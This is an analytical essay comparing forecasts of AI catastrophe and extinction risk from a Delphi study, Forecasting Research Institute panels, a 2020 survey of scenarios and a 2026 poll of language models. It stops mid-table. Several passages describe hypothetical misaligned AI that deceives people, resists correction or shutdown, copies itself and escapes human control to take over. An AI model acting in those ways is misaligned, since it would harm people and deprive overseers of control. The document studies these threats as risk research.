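A risk's mean severity is the average of the five severity levels, weighted by their probabilities. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, gives an example in which levels 1 to 5 have probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Multiplying each level by its probability gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to a mean severity of 2.55.

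Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, companies and governments continue what they already do and add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### Five risks with almost the same severity

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

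| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The order of these five means very little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. The intervals for the chance of catastrophe also overlap. They show only how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, and the experts as a group could be much further from the truth than that.

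Mean severity also understates how seriously the panel took misalignment. Experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than for false information and about the same as for competitive dynamics. It missed the top five because they also gave a high probability to it doing little harm. In their comments, some doubted that current kinds of AI could have goals of their own, while others thought misalignment was unlikely to cause a disaster but could do so very quickly.

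The chance of catastrophe is the more useful figure for existential risk. By that measure, false information drops out of the top five, and misalignment and environmental harm move up. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade-press article about the study, gives the chance of catastrophe from environmental harm as 17%.

### What mitigation would change

Experts expected pragmatic efforts to reduce the mean severity of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. They expected the chance of catastrophe to fall by 10 percentage points for competitive dynamics, to 7%, and by 8 points for misalignment, to 9%.

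The experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Environmental harm, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks each stood at 12%, while power centralization stood at 11%, as did inequality and unemployment. They rated no risk below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may have fallen further than others because experts thought they were easier to reduce, because experts knew of efforts already under way, or because those risks started higher. Starting level can't explain all of the difference, since power centralization started higher than competitive dynamics but fell by only 7 points.

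The experts' comments suggest a difference between the two risks. One expert thought AI developers could calm the race between them fairly easily, for example by jointly owning an insurance company that set its members minimum safety standards, but was less sure about races between countries. Another called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

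The scenario may also explain part of the fall. If companies and governments are making sensible efforts to reduce the risks, they have already overcome some of the pressure to race. The 7% estimate is for the danger that would remain if they made these efforts, so it isn't a reason to expect that they will. Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the efforts, so one expert may have pictured modest safety tests and another a strict licensing system.

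The same problem affects the estimates for governance failure (inadequate regulation and oversight). PPC Land reports that governance failure had a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual and a 5% to 10% chance with pragmatic mitigations. But the mitigation scenario assumes that governments make sensible efforts, which means governance has already partly succeeded.

What the 14% includes is also unclear. Governance failure doesn't kill anyone directly, so the figure has to cover disasters that come about through other threats. One expert, who put the chance at 40%, reasoned that governance failure leads to racing and unsafe releases, which produce powerful and dangerous AI. The 14% suggests that experts connect weak governance with catastrophe, but it doesn't measure how much of the danger better rules would remove.

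### What worried the experts most

All 272 experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years, this time from the full list. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%), and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). PPC Land reports 18% for misalignment, though its article wrongly lists fraud and scams as the top concern.

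No single risk dominated the panel's concerns. The leading risk got only about twice the 12.5% that each would have received if every expert had picked three of the 24 at random. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization and dangerous capabilities came near the top whether the experts were asked about severity or concern.

Overreliance on AI, by contrast, ranks 8th for concern but 20th for severity. One expert who chose it as a top concern described a slow loss of human judgment that would be very hard to reverse once institutions depended on AI, which sounds much like gradual disempowerment. The severity scale has no obvious place for such a loss, because its ten areas of harm include deaths, money, privacy and civil rights, but not people's ability to make decisions for themselves. The low severity rank is therefore weak evidence that overreliance is a minor long-term danger.

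### Who is vulnerable and who should act

Experts rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for addressing it. They considered AI users and members of the public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but at most moderately responsible. They assigned the most responsibility to companies that develop general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought information, finance and national security were the most vulnerable of 14 economic sectors.

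Saeri and colleagues argue that this creates bad incentives. A developer that slows down to make its AI safer bears the burden, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Aviation and nuclear power have a similar gap between those who can prevent accidents and those who suffer from them, but mandatory standards, inspections and liability give companies in those industries a reason to be careful. AI has few rules of this kind. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) quotes Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, who says that laws, treaties and other collective action may therefore become necessary.

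The gap would be smaller in an existential catastrophe, because AI developers would be among the victims. But one expert explained that developers might rush anyway, because a company could earn trillions of dollars if its AI automated the economy, and nobody would be left to hold it liable if the AI caused human extinction. A company's caution also gives its own employees only limited protection, because they are still in danger from other companies' recklessness.

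Some experts disagreed about who was responsible. One compared blaming regulators for AI risks to blaming judges for crimes. Another compared AI developers to knife makers, who could prevent stabbings only by making blunt, useless knives. The disagreement may be partly about the word "responsible", which the study used to cover the ability to address a risk, the duty to do so, and a role in causing the harm. Experts who call governments highly responsible may mean only that governments ought to act, not that weak regulation caused the problem.

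### A catastrophe without deaths

One expert pointed out that a financial loss could easily count as a catastrophe. If a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion in total. That would meet the study's threshold even if society as a whole were flourishing.

Other experts thought that AI had already passed the threshold. Several used a figure of $20 billion a year, probably because it adds up to $100 billion over five years. They thought fraud or cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than that. An expert who adds up losses this way should put the chance of catastrophe close to 100%, while one who imagines a single enormous disaster might put it at 2%, so an average of such answers doesn't describe either view.

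The levels of harm are also hard to compare. Permanent authoritarian rule across the world and a financial loss of $100 billion both count as catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

It is also unclear whether experts counted all harm in which AI played a part or only the harm AI added. In a related comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post about the study, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of only AI. If they barely changed, AI might simply have become associated with dangers that already existed. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of a panel about cyberattacks that use AI and the other half about all cyberattacks.

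These problems weaken the study's best-known finding, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the results, points out that most established approaches to managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That is clearly right if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but less clear if it is $100 billion in lost income, especially if AI also brings large benefits. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, and note that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks above or below it.

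### Counting the same disaster more than once

Many disasters would fit several of the 24 categories. Saeri and colleagues put a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could also happen through misalignment or an accident. But they accept that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon would plausibly belong in both. Misalignment also overlaps with dangerous capabilities, because the definition of misalignment includes AI systems that use deception or manipulation to seek power.

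If two companies race each other and a hasty release lets a misaligned system escape control, an expert could reasonably count the same disaster under competitive dynamics, governance failure, misalignment and dangerous capabilities. At least one expert seems to have thought this way, and revised the ratings for competitive dynamics after concluding that racing could lead to quite severe disasters of other kinds.

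This is one reason not to add the percentages. The top five alone add up to 89.9%, and the 18 risks rated at 10% or more add up to at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability. If those 18 risks were independent, at exactly 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But they aren't independent, and a single event could count toward many of them. If they overlapped completely, the overall chance could be as low as the highest individual figure, 21.5%. The experts weren't asked for an overall chance, and MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warn against calculating one from these figures.

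How the risks were categorized probably also affected the vote on top concerns. Someone worried about losing control of AI could choose misalignment, dangerous capabilities, loss of human agency or multi-agent risks (harm from the way AI systems interact), while someone worried about engineered viruses, nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons or hacking had one obvious choice, weapons and cyberattacks. This may partly explain why weapons and cyberattacks came first.

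### Who rated which risks

Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks and 68 for competitive dynamics. Specialists know more about a risk, but they may also have chosen to work on it because it worried them. Since a different group rated each risk, a high position in the ranking may partly reflect a more pessimistic group. The finding that environmental harm would stay above 10% even with mitigations comes from only 34 people.

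The panel as a whole may also have been more worried than other experts. Of 826 people who were invited directly or recommended by a colleague, 163 completed the survey, and others volunteered through the public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually concerned about AI. AI Impacts could check for this in its 2023 survey by looking at respondents who had hardly thought about the dangers of advanced AI. That check isn't possible here because everyone on the panel specialized in AI risk.

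The reported chances of catastrophe are means, not medians. If a quarter of raters put the chance at 60% and everyone else put it at 8%, the mean would be 21%, close to the figures for the two highest risks. Saeri and colleagues say experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so the typical expert may have given a noticeably lower number than the mean.

The panel's specialists had no proven record of accurate forecasting, and forecasters who considered disasters with a much higher death toll gave far lower probabilities. However, the panel finished in November 2025, before AI agents broke into real organizations' systems in 2026. Those incidents might have led some experts to raise their estimates for dangerous capabilities or misalignment.

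### Why this doesn't rank extinction risks

The top level of the severity scale starts at a million deaths and has no upper limit, so a pandemic that killed two million people would count the same as one that killed everyone. Suppose experts gave two risks the same 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the first could cause only financial crises, while one in ten catastrophes from the second led to human extinction, the second would carry a 2% chance of extinction and the first none.

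Extinction would count as a catastrophe, so if the panel's answers were consistent, its average estimate of the chance that dangerous capabilities would cause extinction by 2030 would be at most 21.5%. It would probably be far lower, because a catastrophe can be much smaller than extinction.

The five-year limit matters just as much, because a threat that develops slowly will rank low on harm before 2030, however bad its final result. Gradual disempowerment is the clearest example, but a misaligned AI system that waited until it was powerful enough to resist correction would also do most of its harm too late to count. One expert chose loss of human agency as a top concern partly because the best opportunities to prevent the worst outcomes might come before 2030, even if the outcomes came later.

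Saeri and colleagues propose another Delphi study to improve the severity scale. Adding separate levels for the death of a tenth of humanity and for losses from which humanity could never recover would show whether the same risks still ranked highest. Experts would also need to consider a longer period, which would make their answers more relevant to existential risk but harder to check.

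## Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

The Delphi panel looked five years ahead, and a $100 billion loss counted as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts of much deadlier events over much longer periods, first in a 2022 tournament and now through a panel that regularly answers new questions. In May and June 2026, this panel's median expert gave AI a 2% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

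### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams that discussed the questions and wrote the arguments on each side. The organizers paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful.

Accuracy is hard to reward when nobody will know the answer until 2100, so for long-term questions the Institute also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. Ezra Karger, its research director, described an experiment on this method to 80,000 Hours. Members of the public who tried to match superforecasters' answers to short-term questions were about as accurate as people who earned money for being right, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. There is no such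 evidence yet for events decades away.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left. The experts in each row specialize in that row's subject, except in the last row, which covers all the experts.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
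|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The AI forecasts come from Hadshar, who wrote up that part of the tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute. The nuclear forecasts come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the pathogen forecasts from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the totals from the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

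Superforecasters rated nuclear weapons as the threat most likely to kill a tenth of humanity, almost twice as likely as AI. They rated AI as the most likely to cause extinction, about five times as likely as nuclear weapons. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast suggests that they expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones. A likely reason is that a hostile AI system could keep looking for survivors, whereas a nuclear war ends.

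The experts ranked AI first for both outcomes. The two groups disagreed most about engineered pathogens. The biology experts' estimate of the chance that these would cause extinction was 100 times the superforecasters' estimate, but only seven biology experts answered that question in the final survey. The Institute had kept the question out of the main tournament because debating how a pathogen could kill everyone might give ideas to someone who wanted to do it.

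Like the experts and superforecasters, Ord puts AI first. He gives it a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120, compared with about 3% for engineered pathogens and 0.1% for nuclear war. The superforecasters instead put nuclear weapons second.

Hadshar summarizes the teams' arguments about AI. Skeptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult. They argued that an AI system would gain little from hunting down millions of people in remote places and might prefer to look for resources in space. More worried participants replied that AI might attack first to avoid being switched off, use up resources that people need, or cool the planet to suit its own machines. Several AI systems might also fight one another and harm people in the process.

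Both groups still gave AI the largest share when the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. But when it asked about spending $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on them, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear weapons first. Superforecasters may have seen AI as a smaller problem overall than nuclear weapons, but a more neglected one.

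### Why debate changed few minds

In their first private forecasts, AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. After four months of debate, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger doubts that this change shows much about persuasion, because news about AI may also have influenced the experts.

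Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially about a future so distant that they wouldn't be embarrassed if they were wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The difference between the long-term and short-term forecasts has another explanation, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous in 2050 has no reason to predict anything unusual for 2024.

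The format probably didn't help. In comments on the announcement, participants recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and arguing with anonymous users. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project. It says it recruited 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. Karger says the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 25% and the skeptics at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and mostly came to understand one another's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged.

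They also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the argument. The best one they found would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point on average. If an independent evaluator such as METR concluded that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, the skeptics would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%. But they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance.

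Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave AI a roughly 90% chance of outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group put the chance of extinction or a similarly terrible outcome at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. Someone who gives a tiny probability to such an outcome by 2100 may therefore still think that AI is one of the greatest dangers humanity will face.

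### What the first results showed

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

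Across all 38 questions, though, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

The Institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found no significant relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about extinction.

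Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to be less worried. Among the top fifth by this measure, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. This is weak evidence that the risk is low. The AI experts' figure comes from only five people, and superforecasters scored better mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a small community and often discuss forecasts.

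The mistakes about AI progress are more relevant, because superforecasters' views of the risk depended on how capable they expected AI to become. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labor. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. As Hadshar quotes it, the follow-up question wasn't limited to extinction caused by AI, so other dangers may account for some of the increase. Participants made their last forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and many would probably give higher numbers today.

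### The 2026 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025. It includes more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The Institute has also started repeating earlier questions to see how opinions change, as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes.

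The ninth wave of questions, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered major risks. The panel considered two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

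| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference between the two futures as roughly fivefold, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

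These experts seem less worried than those in the 2022 tournament, who gave AI a 12% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100 without assuming rapid progress. But the groups were quite different. The tournament recruited partly from people who study existential risk, and about 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

If progress is rapid, the median expert on the 2026 panel sees a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100. The Institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. These medians imply roughly a 5% chance of a catastrophe from other causes, whether progress is rapid or slow. So experts seem to expect rapid progress to increase the risk from AI without much changing the risk from other causes.

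AI's share also depends on what experts count as an AI catastrophe. Those who gave it a large share argued that AI is becoming so widespread that it is hard to imagine a disaster that doesn't involve it. On that view, a nuclear war in which generals used AI to analyze intelligence might count, even if the war would have happened without AI. Experts who gave AI a smaller share treated nuclear war and pandemics as separate dangers.

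Experts and superforecasters generally expected an AI disaster smaller than extinction, but the public did not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. In 2022, superforecasters were less worried than experts about extinction, but they were slightly more pessimistic about this smaller disaster. This suggests that they expect AI to do serious harm but doubt it will kill people on an enormous scale.

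The forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems that use AI came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. This ranking is for disasters that might kill 50 people. A faulty control system could easily kill that many, but killing a tenth of humanity that way would be much harder.

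The panel also considered the spread of authoritarianism, a danger that may not involve any deaths. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, currently count as authoritarian in the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three will. Experts who expected more countries to become authoritarian thought AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

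This is one of the few forecasts that bear on power concentration, but it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from AI. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries in the top ten to stay about the same. That could be true even with a 25% chance of two more, because a median forecast gives little information about less likely outcomes. And a country that becomes authoritarian by 2040 may later become democratic again.

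### How the Institute first reported the scenarios

Combining the panel's two estimates for 2100, 2% and 10%, requires knowing how likely slow and rapid progress are. The first wave of the panel seemed to provide those probabilities. The Institute originally reported the results as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, with a moderate scenario in between.

Critics noticed that the Institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of AI progress, not how likely each scenario was. An expert could predict that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario while thinking that rapid progress had almost no chance of happening. Similarly, someone who expects a candidate to get 45% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will lose.

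By early December 2025, the Institute had corrected its report. It now says the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Multiplying the 10% risk in the rapid scenario by 23% would repeat the original mistake.

Another criticism was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Experts who expected less progress had no scenario that matched their view. One of the report's authors replied that they only had to choose the closest match, so the slow scenario also covered slower progress. The author added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. AI has advanced quickly since 2025, and the slow scenario now looks less plausible than it did then, at least for mental work.

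### Why one study gives 21% and another 1% or less

In the Delphi study, experts gave each of the two highest-rated risks about a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. In the 2026 forecasts, the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was between 0.08% and 1%. The Delphi figure is at least 20 times as high, even though it covers only one category of risk. The two studies differed in several ways.

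| | Delphi study | LEAP, wave 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths needed | More than 1 million | More than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million |
| Other harm that counts | Over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy | None |
| What the figure covers | One of 24 risks | Any catastrophe that AI directly causes |
| Assumption about the future | No new measures against AI risks | Slow or rapid AI progress |
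| Respondents | Specialists in AI risk and governance | Experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy |
| Type of average | Mean | Median |
| Chance by 2030 | About 21% | 0.08% to 1% |

The LEAP experts' forecasts ranged from 1% or less to about 16%, depending on the kind of harm. LEAP's question about a smaller disaster had the same financial threshold as the Delphi study. The experts gave that disaster a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, which is much closer to the Delphi figure. The two questions still differ, because LEAP's also counts a disaster that causes 50 deaths but doesn't count damage to democracy.

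Some Delphi experts also counted smaller financial losses that add up over several years. In 2025 the FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses. Even with slow AI progress, LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028. At that rate, total losses from 2026 onward would pass $100 billion in 2029, though many of these crimes won't involve AI.

Estimates also depend on the death toll being forecast. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity and a 0.8% chance that one would kill more than 10%. Biology experts gave 10.25% and 3%. Raising the death toll tenfold therefore lowered the estimate by a factor of about five among superforecasters and about 3.4 among biology experts.

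Going from 1 million deaths to 800 million takes almost three tenfold increases. If each increase lowered the probability as much as in the pathogen forecasts, a 21% chance of 1 million deaths would become a 0.2% to 0.6% chance of 800 million, which is within LEAP's range. This is only an illustration, because AI catastrophes may not follow the same pattern as pandemics, and much of the Delphi study's 21% may represent financial losses instead of deaths.

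The choice of respondents and the type of average probably also explain some of the difference, but the two studies would probably have produced very different numbers even with the same experts. Researchers would have to give both groups the same questions to measure how much the choice of respondents matters.

### How wording changes small probabilities

Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Institute ran the public survey in which college graduates gave far lower estimates after seeing the odds of rare events. At first, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. Both estimates fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

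The Institute then showed people from the same survey its list of rare events and asked again. The median for extinction from AI fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than before, although the respondents had received no new information about AI. The median for extinction from any cause fell to one in 15 million.

Karger thinks that many people don't distinguish clearly between numbers such as 2% and one in 300,000, because they rarely deal with such small probabilities. He cites an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

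The lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. When the Institute removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the smallest one that remained, so they may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. Examples can also raise an estimate. During Karger's interview, the host Luisa Rodriguez guessed that fewer than one in a million Americans die from a bee or wasp sting. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the guess to one in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about one in 50,000.

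When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute hadn't repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. One of its employees argued in the comments on its announcement that the effect would be weaker for them, because experts already have opinions about these risks and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a much weaker effect could be enormous. An effect a thousand times weaker would still make the estimates 600 times lower, reducing the AI experts' 3% to one in 20,000.

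The change in wording affected AI's share of the danger much less. The public's estimate for AI was 40% of its estimate for all causes before people saw the examples, and 50% afterward. This is only one survey, and some people may have picked neighboring numbers from the list. But it suggests that forecasts like these are more reliable for comparing threats than for judging how likely each one is.

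## What specialists and AI models name as the likeliest cause

Researchers can compare threats directly by asking people to assume that AI has caused an existential catastrophe and then say what went wrong. Specialists who answered this question in 2020 were divided between several scenarios, although the typical respondent gave misaligned AI about half of the total probability. In November 2026, AI language models answering a similar question almost unanimously named AI systems that escape human control. Neither result shows how likely a catastrophe is. The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they probably learned from much the same text.

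### How the likeliest cause can be an unlikely event

A threat can be the most likely cause of extinction and still be very unlikely to occur. The numbers in this table are invented and cover one century.

| Event | Chance that it happens | Chance of extinction if it happens | Chance of extinction this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI system takes over | 2% | 25% | 0.5% |
| An AI-assisted pandemic kills millions | 20% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
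| AI-assisted cyberattacks shut down power grids on several continents | 30% | 0.01% | 0.003% |

Someone with these beliefs should name the takeover as the most likely cause of extinction, because it accounts for about 92% of the total in the last column. Yet they give the takeover a 2% chance of happening and think the pandemic is ten times as likely.

People can also leave out a threat that they would call fairly likely if asked about it. In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked roughly 1,450 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimates that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. But in its earlier survey of Americans, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at around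 15%. The two surveys covered different countries, so they don't show how any one person would answer both questions.

### The specialists' answers in 2020

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports replies from 75 of the 135 AI safety or governance researchers contacted in August 2020. Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then gave a probability for each of five scenarios and for "other scenarios".

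| Name in the survey | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and people eventually die out or permanently lose all influence |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence |
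| War | People fight a catastrophic war that would not have been catastrophic without advances in AI |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside such a war |

The first scenario comes from a book by Bostrom, and the next two from an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey, illustrates part 1 with a police robot ordered to reduce the crime rate. The robot might make crimes harder to report, then deceive people so that they don't correct the problem.

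The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

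The apparent tie also depends on how the survey divided the threats. Three of the five scenarios involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave those three a combined probability of 50%. This is more than the sum of their separate medians because respondents who thought misalignment likely often favored different versions of it. Misaligned AI would probably have come first by a wide margin if the survey had listed it as a single option.

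Of the respondents, 69% had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence", the scenario in which one AI system suddenly takes over, since their first year in the field. They had not necessarily become less worried about AI overall, because they may have come to think that some other disaster would happen first.

The chance of each scenario also depends on the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at all. Astral Codex Ten reports a median of about 10%, with individual estimates from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying 10% by 50% gives roughly a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, and a little over 1% for each individual scenario. These figures are rough, because the product of two medians may not match any respondent's view. The post is wrong to describe the 10% as the chance that unaligned AI causes human extinction, because the figure also covers war and misuse,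 and an existential catastrophe can leave people alive.

### Problems with the scenarios

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter pointed out that this could also cover disasters that a well-aligned system would have prevented, such as a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases. The researchers had meant to include them and accepted that they should have said so, though they doubted that most participants had thought of them.

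The scenarios also overlap. For instance, one side in a war might release an AI system and then lose control of it. Some of the people who chose "Other" described variations on the three misalignment scenarios, so the 50% figure for misaligned AI may be too low.

One reader used the results to calculate that work on improving cooperation was about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke replied that the survey couldn't support that conclusion, partly because one kind of work can reduce several threats. For example, better cooperation might make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

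Clarke later proposed a different classification in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*. It separates misaligned AI that seeks power from the ways AI could worsen other dangers, and it lists a lasting totalitarian regime separately. Like Ord, Clarke distinguishes sources of existential risk from risk factors. When a commenter suggested classifying dangerous technologies as risk factors, Clarke kept them as sources but admitted that the boundary was fuzzy.

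The survey is now mostly of historical interest. It took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and it had no separate scenario for a coup or for gradual disempowerment, though part 1 of "What failure looks like" resembles gradual disempowerment.

### The answers of 241 language models

On November 6, 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question's wording came from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model also had to choose the most likely primary cause from the four groups that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. Kauk repeated every query five times.

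The models' median estimate was 10%, twice the researchers' median. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. For the cause, the models chose as follows:

| Cause | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Rogue AI | 88% |
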